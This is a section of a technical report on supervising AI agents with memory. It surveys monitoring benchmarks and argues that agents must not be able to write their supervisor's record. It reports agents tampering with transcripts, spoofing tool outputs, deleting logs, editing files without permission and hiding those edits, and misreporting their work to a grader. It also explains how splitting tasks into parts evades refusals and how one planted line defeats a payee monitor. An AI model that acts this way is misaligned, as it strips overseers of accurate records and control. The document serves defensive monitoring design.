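A supervisor can combine the two methods, using counters and flags to handle the written rules exactly and a language model with a transcript or a summary to look for harm that no rule covers. Performance is really uncertain only for the second job, and nearly all the experiments concern it.

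### Harmful tasks in harmless-looking parts

*Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm*, a 2025 workshop study by Chen, Joshi and colleagues, describes an early experiment. They took 50 agent tasks in eight categories, including fraud, disinformation and harassment, and split each harmful task into parts that seemed innocent. Splitting alone greatly reduced refusals. GPT-4o, for example, refused about 50% of the harmful tasks when it received them whole and about 10% when it received them in parts.

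*Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm* then tested language models as monitors that had to infer the intent behind the parts. The best model was 86% accurate at telling malicious intent from benign, but accuracy dropped drastically when unrelated harmless steps appeared among the harmful ones. Better prompts and groups of monitors didn't reliably help, and stronger models were not automatically better monitors. The study used 50 tasks and models that are now well out of date, so it matters mostly because later work tested the same weakness on a larger scale.

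Much the same researchers followed it with *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, also from 2025. The paper proposes an external monitor that tracks the whole conversation, and introduces DecomposedHarm, a dataset of 4,634 tasks that covers image generation as well as agent work.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, from October 2026, reuses the agent tasks from that dataset and gives a much more detailed comparison. The language model Gemma 4 turned 582 harmful and 583 harmless task sequences into full transcripts with tool calls and simulated results. The harmful tasks had three to thirteen parts, with a median of seven. A second set of transcripts contained prompt injections.

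The benchmark also records when a flag arrives. For each harmful run it marks a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. The results below are for Gemma 4 as the monitor, with thresholds that keep the false alarm rate at or below 10%:

| What the monitor reads and judges | Split-up tasks: flagged at all | Split-up tasks: first flag in the window | Injections: flagged at all | Injections: first flag in the window |
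|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message alone | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
| The whole history, for the intent of all the requests together | 96% | 17% | No usable threshold | – |
| The whole history, for the agent's current action | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |
| Passages extracted from the history | 93% | 50% | 99.5% | 90% |

Memory cuts the share of missed split-up tasks from 22% to between 4% and 7%. The monitor without memory still catches 78%, more than the theory in the last section might suggest. This is probably because at least one of the agent's own messages looks bad by itself in most of these runs, so the tasks are not pure cases of harm that exists only in combination.

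The question a monitor is asked matters as much as what it remembers. The second and third rows use the same history but different questions. When asked about the intent behind the requests, the monitor was useless against injections, with false alarms on at least 63% of harmless runs at any threshold. This makes sense because the user in a run with an injection has asked for nothing wrong, and the malicious text is present even when the agent ignores it. Asking about the agent's current action instead solved this, with almost no loss of performance on the split-up tasks.

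The monitors' weak point is timing. Nearly all the flags outside the window came too early, often at preparatory steps. An early flag on a run that turns out to be harmful is not a serious problem if the goal is to prevent harm, but it suggests that the monitor responds to alarming content and not to what the agent has decided to do. In a further test that supports this, the researchers made copies of harmful runs in which the agent instead refuses at the first harmful step. On most models, the monitors that judged actions still flagged 28–48% of these copies. In actual use, those flags would interrupt an agent that had just behaved well.

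Some of the timing figures are also a little too high, because the thresholds came from the same runs that produced the scores. Fixing the thresholds in advance lowered the share of well-timed flags on split-up tasks by about 12 percentage points on average. The benchmark also can't show how well a monitor would perform against an adversary trying to avoid it, because one model wrote all the transcripts and simulated all the tools.

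### When more history makes a monitor worse

A monitor that reads the full transcript can do worse than one that reads only part of it, even though it has more information, because language models don't use long texts well. The decisive fact may be one line among thousands, and a long run also contains many odd but innocent steps that a model can mistake for evidence of misbehavior.

In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) measured this on simulated bank transfers. The agent must work out from a user's emails how much she owes friends, then pay them. The researchers padded recorded runs with extra email and file searches, from under 10,000 tokens to more than 50,000, and inserted one of four violations: paying an address that differs from the right one by a single letter, paying the wrong person for a named role, splitting a forbidden large payment into several small ones,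 or spending from a budget category the user had excluded. They paired each bad run with a nearly identical harmless one.

Monitors gave each run a suspicion score from 1 to 5. The measure was the suspicion gap, the average score of the bad runs minus the average score of the harmless ones. A gap near zero means the monitor can't tell bad runs from harmless ones, whether it scores them all high or all low.

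When a standard monitor read the entire run, the gap between its suspicion scores for bad and harmless runs shrank as the runs got longer. The paper's abstract says that beyond 30,000 tokens the monitors rated harmless runs as more suspicious than bad ones, but the results section makes the weaker claim that the gap for Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell to nearly zero in the longest runs. In either case, the scores for the longest runs were not useful for telling bad runs from harmless ones. A run of 50,000 tokens is not long for a coding agent.

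The proposed remedy is a ledger of the relevant facts. First, a model with a neutral instruction to parse a log reads the whole run and extracts these facts. Then another model reads only the ledger, compares it with the safety rules and gives the score. For most of the violations, the gap in the longest runs rose from about 0 to more than 1.5.

The neutral instruction also fixed the problem of refusals, which can leave violations undetected. When Claude Haiku 4.5 had to judge runs with split payments directly, it refused in at least 80% of cases, apparently because it treated the question as a request to help with money laundering. However, neutral wording sometimes made the ledger so bland that the second model detected nothing wrong. The weakest model in the study, Claude Haiku 3.5, gained little from the ledger on the harder violations.

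The comparison overstates the ledger's advantage. Yang and colleagues wrote a separate extraction prompt for each of the four violations, specifying what kind of fact the first stage should look for. The standard monitor had one general prompt, which included the instruction that actions without explicit authorisation are not suspicious. Two of the violations, paying the wrong person and spending from an excluded category, are actions the user did not authorise, and the standard monitor did poorly on both at every length. Some of the improvement therefore probably comes from telling the monitor what to look for, which a designer also has to decide when choosing what an automaton should store.

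Other work supports the idea that selection helps. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, the extracted passages gave the best timing on split-up tasks. The paper also cites an experiment by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland in which an agent spread a hidden task over several code submissions. Only a monitor that tracked the build-up of suspicion caught the agent, and showing the monitors more history was not enough.

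Long histories don't harm all models equally. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) varied the length of agent transcripts from 2 to 64 turns. In the condition with the highest scores, average accuracy fell only slightly, from 90.0% on single-turn sessions to 86.3% at 16 turns. But two of the seven monitors that were almost perfect on short sessions were barely better than chance on long ones, and their short-session results didn't predict this. In another condition, where the transcript contained no information about the right answer, accuracy stayed at 50% at every length, which indicates that length alone created neither skill nor bias. Anyone who deploys a monitor therefore has to test that particular model on runs as long as the ones it will read.

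### Finding the step that went wrong

After an alarm, someone has to find out what happened, and a verdict alone doesn't help much when the run has several hundred steps. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models can identify the risky step. Its 596 runs average 24 steps and contain no attacks. In the risky runs, the agent makes a serious mistake on its own, such as submitting a payment without confirming the recipient, or telling the user that an email was sent when the mail tool reported a failure.

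Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the best at deciding whether a run was risky, with an average F1 of 80 out of 100. The published scores imply that it flagged about 350 of the 400 risky runs in the main set and about 33 of the 136 safe ones. Identifying the risky steps and classifying each as one of twelve types of mistake was harder. No model in the main comparison scored above 37 on the strict measure, which requires both the step and the type to be right, while trained human evaluators scored 73. More reasoning effort made no consistent difference.

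That strict score requires both the right position and the right type, and naming the type accounts for a good part of the difficulty. If only the position counts, the best models score around 60 and the humans about 90. Even so, 60 is a modest result, because an answer counts if it is within three steps of the correct position, a range of seven steps in a run of 24.

The results on partial runs are more worrying for a monitor that is supposed to intervene. Wang and colleagues cut off each risky run just after its first risky action and mixed these with 400 beginnings of safe runs. The best average F1 fell to 64. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with almost the same score, caught only about 40% of the risky beginnings, going by the published figures, though it raised false alarms on only 6 or 7% of the safe ones. On complete runs it had caught almost 88%, evidently by relying on later steps, where the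 consequences of the mistake become visible. The two recall figures are not directly comparable, because a different threshold would have caught more risky beginnings but raised more false alarms. Still, the drop in F1 shows that a monitor has less evidence to use when stopping the agent would do the most good.

### Whose history

So far, "history" has meant the history of one run. A company that uses agents every day also has to decide whether to keep a memory for each session, agent, user or group. The equivalence test from the beginning of this section applies here too, and it implies that the memory must cover everyone the rule covers. For example, if a rule limits a team's spending, the same agent can have two histories that differ only in what the rest of the team has spent. A monitor that stores only that agent's spending treats these histories as the same, even when the rule distinguishes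 them.

A memory that resets each session works for rules about one task, but it misses a task that continues in a later session, such as when an agent copies confidential figures into a neutral-looking file on Monday and mails the file on Tuesday. A history for each agent catches this, unless the user starts a second agent to do the mailing. A history for each user links the two agents' actions, but it misses two users who cooperate, and it amounts to a profile of each person's work. A shared memory for a whole group can link all of these actions, but it also mixes in the most unrelated activity.

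Agents can work together without any user arranging it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that agents supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged messages.

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) introduces CSTM-Bench, a benchmark for harm that spreads over many sessions. It has 26 attack scenarios and 28 harmless ones. Half of the harmless scenarios are ordinary work, and the other half resemble an attack in their overall pattern, such as a long series of routine approvals followed by one more request. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged all the scenarios under three arrangements, reading either each session separately, all messages from all sessions in order, or a 50-entry memory that a ranking program filled with the messages it rated most surprising.

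Azarafrooz then made a second version of the attacks, in which another model reworded the suspicious sessions until as many as possible passed as legitimate work when read individually. The model had to leave concrete traces, such as file paths and web addresses, unchanged.

| What the model reads | Attacks caught, original (of 26) | Attacks caught, reworded (of 26) | False alarms, ordinary work (of 14) | False alarms, attack-like work (of 14) |
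|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 26 | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| All messages from all sessions | 23 | 13 | 0 | 7 |
| Memory with 50 entries | 25 | 19 | 0 | 3 |

Catching the original attacks did not require memory across sessions, since the judge without it caught them all, though it also raised many false alarms. The reworded version is a better test of memory, because twelve of its attacks contained no session that looked bad on its own. The model with the full log caught five of those twelve, but it missed six other attacks that the session-by-session judge still caught. In these six, one or a few suspicious sessions were mixed with many that now looked like authorised work, and the model seems to have mistaken the whole sequence for slightly untidy routine work. No log came near the model's limit of a million tokens, so the misses were not caused by lost text.

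The memory with 50 entries did best on the reworded attacks and had the fewest false alarms. Azarafrooz attributes this to the memory filtering out the harmless majority of messages before the model reads anything. That may be right, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Each attack scenario contains 22 to 40 messages, so if one entry holds roughly one message, a 50-entry memory would seldom have had to drop anything. The benefit could instead come from merging similar messages, from their order, or from the system prompt, which was different for this arrangement.

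The samples are also small. The 95% confidence interval is 54% to 86% for 19 out of 26, and 35% to 71% for 14 out of 26. Azarafrooz says that the differences are only directional and that all the models come from one company. Still, the failure of the full log fits what the studies of single runs found, and designers shouldn't assume that a larger context window will fix it.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) tested a shared memory on simulated traffic in which attackers using agents for hacking spread the misuse over many conversations. Its monitor groups conversations and takes into account how many earlier ones had raised scores. With 100 times as much harmless traffic as misuse, and false alarms on 1.47% of harmless conversations, it caught 65.8% of the misuse, against 55% for the best monitor that judged each conversation separately. To catch 85%,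 it needed a false alarm rate of 4.3%, while the monitor without shared memory needed 9.0%. It also raised the alarm after fewer harmful steps.

This is a real gain, but the paper states that it does not solve the problem. About a third of the misuse still went undetected at the lower setting. For a provider with a million harmless conversations a day, a false alarm rate of 1.47% would also mean 14,700 false alarms daily, which a person or another program would have to sort through.

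## Why the agent must not be able to write the supervisor's memory

The experiments on monitors with memory took the stored history as accurate. In practice someone has to write that history, and the agent is a convenient choice because it already produces a running account of its work. The case against letting it do so has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The verdict on a sequence rule depends on the supervisor's memory as well as on the current action.
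2. Anyone who can change the memory can therefore change the verdict while the agent's conduct stays the same.
3. Agents sometimes give false or incomplete accounts of their work. The cause may be a mistake, a summary that drops details, text that a stranger has planted, or an attempt to hide something.
4. So when a monitor relies on memory that the agent writes, a clean verdict is weak evidence that the agent kept the rules.

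### How well the premises hold

The first premise follows from the proof that no per-action check can enforce a sequence rule. The premise applies only to the part of the memory that the rule uses. The office rule uses one bit of memory, so a false entry about the length of the summary would not change any verdict.

The same bit illustrates the second premise. If the agent could reset the bit after opening the confidential note, the monitor would let the email to the supplier through, even though the rule is meant to stop the agent from sending text after reading a confidential file.

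Someone can get a false verdict under this rule only by removing a fact from the memory or keeping it out. Other memories contain permissions, such as a list of documents a manager has approved, and adding a false entry to one of these is enough to get a false verdict. An append-only store that accepts the agent's own entries would stop the agent from deleting the fact that it read the note, but not from adding an approval that nobody gave.

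Some of the evidence for the third premise comes from simple mistakes. One example is the HINTBench agent that falsely reported having sent an email. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) that an early version of the model tended to misrepresent its work by inventing completed steps or inputs. There is now also a fair amount of evidence of planted text and deliberate concealment.

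A clean verdict is weaker evidence that the agent followed the rules if the agent's account is often false in runs where it broke one. Suppose, in an invented example, that 1% of runs contain a violation, and that a monitor with an accurate record catches 90% of these and never raises a false alarm. A clean verdict then lowers the probability of a violation from 1% to about 0.1%. If the agent writes the record and leaves the violation out in half of the bad runs, the monitor catches only 45% of them, and a clean verdict lowers the probability to about 0.55%. If the agent always leaves the violation out, a clean verdict leaves the probability at 1%.

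Random forgetting does much less damage. If the agent fails to log a random 2% of its actions, the monitor still catches about 88% of the bad runs. The supervisor therefore needs to know how often the agent leaves out violations, rather than how often its accounts are wrong overall. It can't estimate that rate from the agent's record, because a bad run with the violation left out looks like a good run.

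If the agent reports a violation in its own account, however, that is fairly strong evidence that it happened, because few mistakes or motives would lead an agent to invent one.

### What "cannot write" means

In any design, the agent has some influence on the record, because its actions cause the entries. "Cannot write" therefore means that the agent cannot decide whether an action produces an entry, set the entry's actor, time, type or source, or alter or delete the entry later. The recorder, a program outside the agent's control, must decide which actions to record, set those fields and prevent the agent from changing or deleting entries.

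| Part of the entry | How the recorder determines it | What could go wrong if the agent determined it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it exists | A fixed list of actions that always produce an entry | The reading of the confidential note is missing |
| Actor | The credentials of the session | The agent's email appears as the worker's |
| Time | The recorder's own clock | An approval that came too late appears to come first |
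| Type | The operation that ran | A payment appears as a lookup |
| Source | The channel through which the data arrived | Text from a web page appears as data from the bank |

The agent still controls some of what the record contains, because it chooses the text of its emails and the recorder has to store that text as it is. If an email contains the sentence "the manager has approved this", the record should show an email from the agent containing that sentence, not an approval.

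A designer can test an arrangement by asking whether the agent could change these parts of the record without acting differently. If two runs contain the same actions and results, their entries should match except for the timestamps, no matter how the agent describes what it did.

Many current agents would fail this test. Pirch and colleagues compare the agent to an untrusted user of an operating system, and its harness, the program that runs it, to the kernel, which controls what the user can do. But the open-source agents they studied, OpenClaw and related agents, can install add-ons written by strangers, and some can modify their own code. An agent that can rewrite its harness can also rewrite the part that keeps the log. Even an agent that can only create tools may be able to set a log entry's type, if the recorder infers the type from the tool's name.

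The restriction must also cover records about other agents. Otherwise, two agents working together could falsify each other's records.

According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a cybersecurity centre at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has called for logs that resist tampering by the agent systems themselves. However, a record the agent cannot write can still be incomplete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) points out that even a tamper-evident log can't show events it never recorded.

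### Agents that tampered with records of their work

The simplest way for an agent to violate the definition is to change, delete or forge entries in the record. The best-documented attempts date from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software vulnerabilities. Some of the tasks in the test, called ExploitGym, were impossible. Many of the agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat, began to exchange messages through a shared store of software packages, and went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found when they examined about 1,300 transcripts.

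To pass a task, an agent had to submit data that proved its success. The agents worked out how to generate this proof without exploiting anything, but they expected the scoring program to read their transcripts and reject a proof obtained in the wrong way. Although OpenAI's setup contained no such check, this expectation gave agents a reason to tamper with the transcripts, and at least 20% of those in the dataset expressed a clear interest in doing so.

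Eventually some agents took control of a component that carries out tool calls, so that the transcript showed one command while a different one ran. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. In one of them, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST".

This technique made the transcript wrong without requiring the agents to touch any stored entry, because the recorder got its information from a component they had taken over. The rule that the agent cannot write the record therefore has to cover the whole path from an action to its entry, not just the log file.

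The technique also had limits, because an agent had to prepare the deception with actions that the transcript did show, and it couldn't remove anything already there. Agents that had seen the illegitimate proof earlier in their runs tried to erase the record of it. Some deleted log files inside their own containers, although they correctly noted in their reasoning that those files were not the copy that mattered. Others tried to force a reset that would have wiped their recent history. METR saw no successful deletion, but it can't rule one out, because a successful deletion might leave no trace and because the agents gained further access to OpenAI's systems after the period METR reviewed.

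The 7% figure comes only from transcripts of agents that had used the unauthorised message board, out of tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, so it is not a rate for agents in general. All the falsified calls that METR found were small and obvious tests. METR looked for larger or subtler ones and found none, but it relied heavily on language models for the search, and they missed some cases that people later noticed.

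OpenAI also reports in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) that the models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs or message logs, but that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding of altered outputs in transcripts that OpenAI supplied. The graders and monitors may use different logs from the transcripts METR received, which would be a reason to keep more than one record of each run.

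Both investigations found that the agents were trying to deceive an automated scorer and showed little or no interest in deceiving people. This is not very reassuring, because a supervisor also consists mostly of programs.

Anthropic's system card describes concealment in more ordinary work. In one case, an earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to edit files it had no permission to edit, then took steps to keep the edits out of the change history. In another, it obtained the exact answer to an estimation question by a forbidden method, then reasoned that the answer it submitted should not be too accurate. The submitted answer misrepresented how the model had worked, even though the model had not tampered with a log.

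Anthropic estimates that such behaviour occurred in less than 0.001% of interactions in internal testing. Its automated monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, its coding agent, and none by the final version of the model. These figures count only detected cover-ups, and Anthropic says the rate may be higher in other kinds of use.

The contrast with the ExploitGym runs suggests that how an agent treats its record depends heavily on circumstances. Those agents faced impossible tasks, expected a program to check their transcripts, and could learn from one another. An average over routine coding sessions is weak evidence of how an agent will treat its record in that situation, which is when the record matters most.

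### When a summary repeats the agent's version

An agent can also influence the memory without access to it if a language model writes the memory from the agent's text. METR ran into this problem during its investigation. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, read and summarise them. They found that it often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

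One agent, for example, used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and gave the change a harmless description. The summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had another instance of GPT-5.6 Sol review the episode, it replied that the first summary might have *overstated* the concern, because the agent had received approval from the message board. The board's other users were agents, many of which were taking part in the attack.

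If a supervisor had used that review as its memory, and had allowed changes to the repository only after approval, its memory would have contained an approval that no authorised person had given. This would have happened without the agent falsifying anything, because the agent described its situation in its own terms and a model then repeated that description as fact.

METR reports no specific evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol understated the deception on purpose, and it did not measure how often such problems occurred. Better prompts partly fixed them. But the finding still matters for any monitor that keeps a running summary, because each new summary builds on the last and may carry an early misstatement through the rest of the run. It also matters for the ledger that Yang and colleagues tested, if the model that extracts the facts records the agent's statements as facts.

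A partial safeguard is to require the summary to cite the entry behind each claim and the source of that entry. A claim that "the change had approval" would then have to cite an approval from someone with the authority to give it. Ordinary code can check whether such an entry exists, even if a language model has to judge the rest of the summary.

The summary a harness writes to shorten the agent's message list is a worse choice for the supervisor's memory. It is meant to help the agent continue, and OpenAI lists abuse of this shortening among the ways its models tried to tamper with their logs.

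### Planted text that a monitor takes for fact

Outsiders can also get text to the monitor through the agent's inputs. The agent reads a web page or an email, the record stores what it read, and the monitor later treats a line from that text as an established fact. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) measured how much this can damage a monitor with memory.

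Instead of running agents, they replayed tool calls from recorded runs through MonPoly, an existing program that checks sequences of events against rules written in temporal logic. The runs came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel and office tasks while an attacker tries to redirect them with injected instructions. The main set, all from GPT-4o without any defences, had 123 harmless runs and 6,680 with an injection, of which 1,931 ended in a successful attack.

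The researchers started with five generic rules. Each covers one class of risky action, such as deleting something, moving money or sending data out, and requires an earlier approval. For deletions, the monitor raises an alarm when

destructive(*a*) ∧ ¬◆approved(*a*),

where ◆ means "at some earlier point in the run". Together, the five rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks and 29.3% of the harmless runs. In about half of the successful attacks, an alarm came before the final harmful call, and in another 18% it came at that call.

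On this data, these sequence rules worked as per-action checks. An AgentDojo run has only one user message, at the start, so the user never gets a chance to approve anything. The approval condition therefore never affected the verdicts, and the researchers note that a list of keywords would have produced the same ones. By contrast, in τ-bench, a benchmark where the agent has to ask the user for confirmation before it changes anything, 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs contained explicit permission before the change.

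An early error in the study shows that a false permission can enter the memory without an attacker. The program recognised approvals by looking for certain strings in tool names. One of these was "ack", for "acknowledge", which also occurs in "Slack". The program also counted some read-only tools as approvals or payments. Correcting both errors raised detection from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered the share of harmless runs flagged from 31.7% to 29.3%.

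The banking tasks show what real memory adds. In one pair of runs, the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the harmless run, the money goes to a supplier who appears in the transactions. In the attacked run, it goes to an account number that appears only in the text of an email. The transfer itself does not show which run is which, so the researchers replaced the generic payment rule with one that raises an alarm when

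transfer(*p*) ∧ ¬◆known_payee(*p*).

The monitor treated a payee as known if its account number had appeared earlier in the run in a structured sender or recipient field. With this memory, the share of harmless banking runs it flagged fell from 44.0% to 24.0%, but the share of successful attacks it detected also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. A similar rule for emails, based on known contacts, reduced false alarms from 15.2% to 10.9% and detection from 42.5% to 39.2%.

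The improvement in banking is real, but its size is uncertain. The false alarm rate fell from 44.0% to 24.0%, but with only 25 harmless runs, that is a drop from eleven false alarms to six, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap widely. In the pooled recordings from all models, the new rule removed 75 false alarms from 700 harmless banking runs, or about 11 percentage points. The reported *p*-value is very small, but because the new rule can only remove alarms, the *p*-value mostly confirms that a looser rule raises fewer of them. The better evidence is that the rule removed a larger share of the false alarms than of the correct ones.

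The researchers then attacked the monitor's memory by adding one line that named the attacker's account to each run the payee rule had flagged. When the line was formatted as a structured record, or as a quotation of one, the monitor accepted the attacker as a known payee and dropped 94.0% of its 403 alarms. For emails, the same change reversed 99.0% of 203 alarms. A mention in ordinary prose reversed none, because the monitor checked for a specific format. The researchers point out that the attack worked on the monitor alone and didn't require a language model to accept the planted line as true.

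If an attacker planted such a line in every run, detection in banking would fall from 70.0% to about 4%. The generic rule, which has no memory to falsify, reaches 79.2%, so memory that an attacker can write to may be worse than no memory.

An obvious repair is to accept payees only from tool results and ignore other text. This doesn't work, because injected text can itself take the form of a tool result. The email rule already had this restriction, and it still lost 99.0% of its alarms. The repair that worked was to accept a payee only from the answer to a lookup that the agent had actually issued:

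known(*p*) ↔ ●(lookup(*t*) ∧ ○result(*t*, *p*)).

The symbol ● refers to the previous event and ○ to the next one, so the formula matches a result with the request that came just before it. A planted record has no such request before it, so the monitor ignores it.

| What the monitor remembers (banking) | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Alarms that one planted line reverses |
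|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the verdict | 79.2% | 44.0% | – |
| Payees from any text in the right format | 70.0% | 24.0% | 94.0% |
| Payees from answers to issued lookups | 70.0% | 24.0% | 0% |

The last two rows differ only under attack, so a developer who tested both monitors only on ordinary runs would see no difference and could easily deploy the one that a single line defeats.

The 0% result applies only to the kind of attack Kekatos and colleagues tried. The repair would not help against an attacker who can forge a matching lookup or who controls the tool that answers it. An email the agent fetches is also an answer to a request, so the rule has to distinguish a bank's list of transactions from a message that merely contains one. The researchers propose further conditions, including that an approval must name the exact payee and amount, but the recordings lacked the information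 to test them.

Because the study replayed old runs, it also can't show how a live agent would react to a refused payment, but it does show that the verdict can depend on where an entry came from. The monitor needs an accurate record of which lookups took place, and it can't rely on the agent to supply one, since an agent under a stranger's influence might report a lookup that never happened.

### If the agent is well aligned

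One might object that an agent that reliably does what its users want would not try to falsify the supervisor's record, so blocking its write access would only add overhead.

This objection is partly right, since an agent that rarely misbehaves also rarely has anything to hide. But good intentions don't prevent mistakes or lossy summaries, and the planted line in the AgentDojo study worked without any bad intention on the agent's part. The objection is also circular if the record is part of the evidence that the agent is aligned, because the company would be relying on the agent's own account to justify trusting that account.

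Developers also learn about a model's alignment gradually, and often after they have started using it. Anthropic writes in the Mythos Preview system card that when it first deployed the earlier versions internally, it did not know how much risk they posed. Its regular automated audits could not easily reproduce the long sessions on networked computers in which the problems occurred.

Better alignment does not necessarily mean lower risk. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) says Claude Mythos Preview appears to be the best-aligned model the company had released, yet rates the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The model was more capable, including at getting around restrictions, and people gave it more autonomy. Anthropic was judging its own product, but the finding of higher risk was not in its favour.

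The objection is reasonable when little is at stake. If an agent is sorting holiday photographs that are backed up, an ordinary log that the agent could overwrite is probably good enough. The case for a barrier gets stronger as the agent gains access to money, other people's data or the systems that supervise it.

### The agent's explanation as testimony

A stronger objection is that a record without the agent's own words would lose some of the best evidence. A log of system calls shows that a program sent some bytes, but not why. For this reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log an agent's reasoning along with its actions, including the plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. It also recommends that deployers make the logs tamper-evident.

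The July incident supports this. The agents worked hard to falsify their tool calls but seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning, which OpenAI describes as highly explicit about the deception. Much of what METR could say about their motives came from that reasoning. METR isn't sure why the agents didn't disguise it, but mentions one possibility. OpenAI tries to avoid training on the models' reasoning, so the agents may never have learned to treat it as something a scorer reads.

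An agent's explanation can be honest but leave out something important. In a small number of training episodes, Anthropic found internal signs that Claude Mythos Preview was considering how a grader would score its work, though its written reasoning didn't mention this. In one episode, these unstated considerations included how to keep the grader from noticing certain actions.

The solution is to keep the agent's explanation as testimony. The recorder stores it as an entry of type "statement", with the agent as its source and the time from the recorder's own clock, so the agent controls only the words. The entry shows that the agent made the statement at that time, but the supervisor needs other evidence to determine whether the statement is true.

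A supervisor can then treat the agent's statements as grounds for stopping it, but not as permission to act. If the agent writes that it is working around a scanner, the supervisor can stop the run on that statement alone, since a mistaken stop causes only a short delay. If the agent writes that the manager approved the email to the supplier, the supervisor should look for the manager's own approval of that document and refuse the email if there is none.

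A reviewer can also compare the agent's testimony with the other entries. When the office agent reports that it has sent the summary to Maria, the mail provider's log will show whether it did. A mismatch gives the reviewer a specific step to examine, but it doesn't prove bad intent, because the agent may have misread an error message.

The label helps only if the monitor uses it. A program that checks for an approval can ignore every "statement" entry. A language model that reads the whole record may still find a well-written excuse persuasive, as GPT-5.6 Sol apparently did when it reviewed transcripts for METR. As a precaution, the model could judge the actions and results before reading the agent's explanation, and any change in its verdict could be stored for a reviewer. Legitimate but unusual work would cause some extra alarms at the first stage, but the explanation could clear up many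 of them.

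## How to build an append-only record outside the agent's reach

The recorder that decides which actions produce an entry is a program, with files, passwords and an administrator. An agent that can reach any of these can change the record, however good the recorder's rules are. Designers therefore use separate accounts and storage rules to prevent most changes, and cryptography to let an outsider detect changes by people those rules don't stop, such as the company's own administrators.

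### A separate account, on a path the agent can't avoid

The recorder should run under its own operating-system account, preferably on another machine, and the agent's account should have no permission to write to the recorder's program, settings or files. Many agents lack this separation. Pirch and colleagues, acting as an outsider who could only send messages to the agents, tried to gain write access to the log files of four open-source agents and succeeded with three. One of those three was built with security as its main goal, and another ran inside a container.

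Even a well-protected log won't include an email that a script sends without going through the gateway. To prevent this, only the gateway should have the password for the mail account, so that a script can't log in on its own, and the network should block every other route to the mail server. To send an email, the agent passes the text and the address to the gateway, which writes the log entry, then logs in and sends the message.

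The agent also must not hold the credential that the recorder uses to add entries, because it could then forge them. That credential should permit only adding entries, so that someone who takes over the recorder can add false entries but can't delete the earlier true ones.

Telling an agent to respect a boundary is no substitute for enforcing it. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) gave three language models a system prompt requiring explicit approval before any dangerous action, but they still permitted 78% of the dangerous operations. That figure is on the high side because Jing counts a request for confirmation as permission, assuming that an agent working alone would grant its own request.

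Jing's own architecture keeps the policy check, the policy file and the log outside the area the agent can write to, and relies on an operating-system sandbox to enforce this. Jing replayed commands designed to get around the policy, once with the sandbox and once without it. In 45 of 88 valid pairs, the system refused the command with the sandbox on but ran it with the sandbox off, and the reverse never happened.

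The sandbox also had a gap in its protection against deletion. It blocked writes everywhere outside the agent's workspace, but it blocked deletions only on the disk volume that held the workspace. One test command deleted a decoy file on another volume without an error. Deleting a log is at least as harmful as editing it, so a designer has to test both writes and deletions on every disk that holds a copy.

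### Append-only files and write-once storage

An operating system can also limit what the recorder's own account may do. On Linux, for example, programs can add text to the end of a file marked append-only, but they can't overwrite, shorten, rename or delete it. Pirch and colleagues recommend append-only storage for agent logs. They also mention mandatory access control, in which a system-wide policy controls who may write to a file and the file's owner can't relax it.

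An administrator with full rights can remove the append-only attribute. Administrators do this routinely, because they must remove it to replace a full log file with an empty one. The attribute therefore stops an agent with ordinary rights, but not one that has gained full rights on the machine.

Write-once storage moves the restriction to a separate system, often a cloud service, which blocks deletion of a file before a set date. Amazon's S3 storage service has a "governance" mode, in which users with a special permission can still delete a protected file early, and a "compliance" mode, in which not even the account's root user can. Closing the account still removes the data, and the company has to trust Amazon to apply the rule.

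The retention period also has to be longer than the time between audits. If an auditor comes every three months and the storage protects files for 30 days, anyone with ordinary deletion rights could have deleted two thirds of the record made since the last visit.

S3 also protects only individual versions of a file, so a writer can still upload a newer version under the same name. Readers get the newer version unless they ask for the older one. A monitor that loads the log by name could therefore read a false version even though the true one is still stored unchanged.

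Storage rules also do little to convince outsiders, who must rely on the company's word that the rules were in force the whole time. Cryptographic methods address this by making changes detectable even when nothing prevented them.

### A chain of hashes

A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a widely used one, always produces 32 bytes, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two inputs with the same fingerprint. In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each entry also covers the fingerprint before it:

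h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i).

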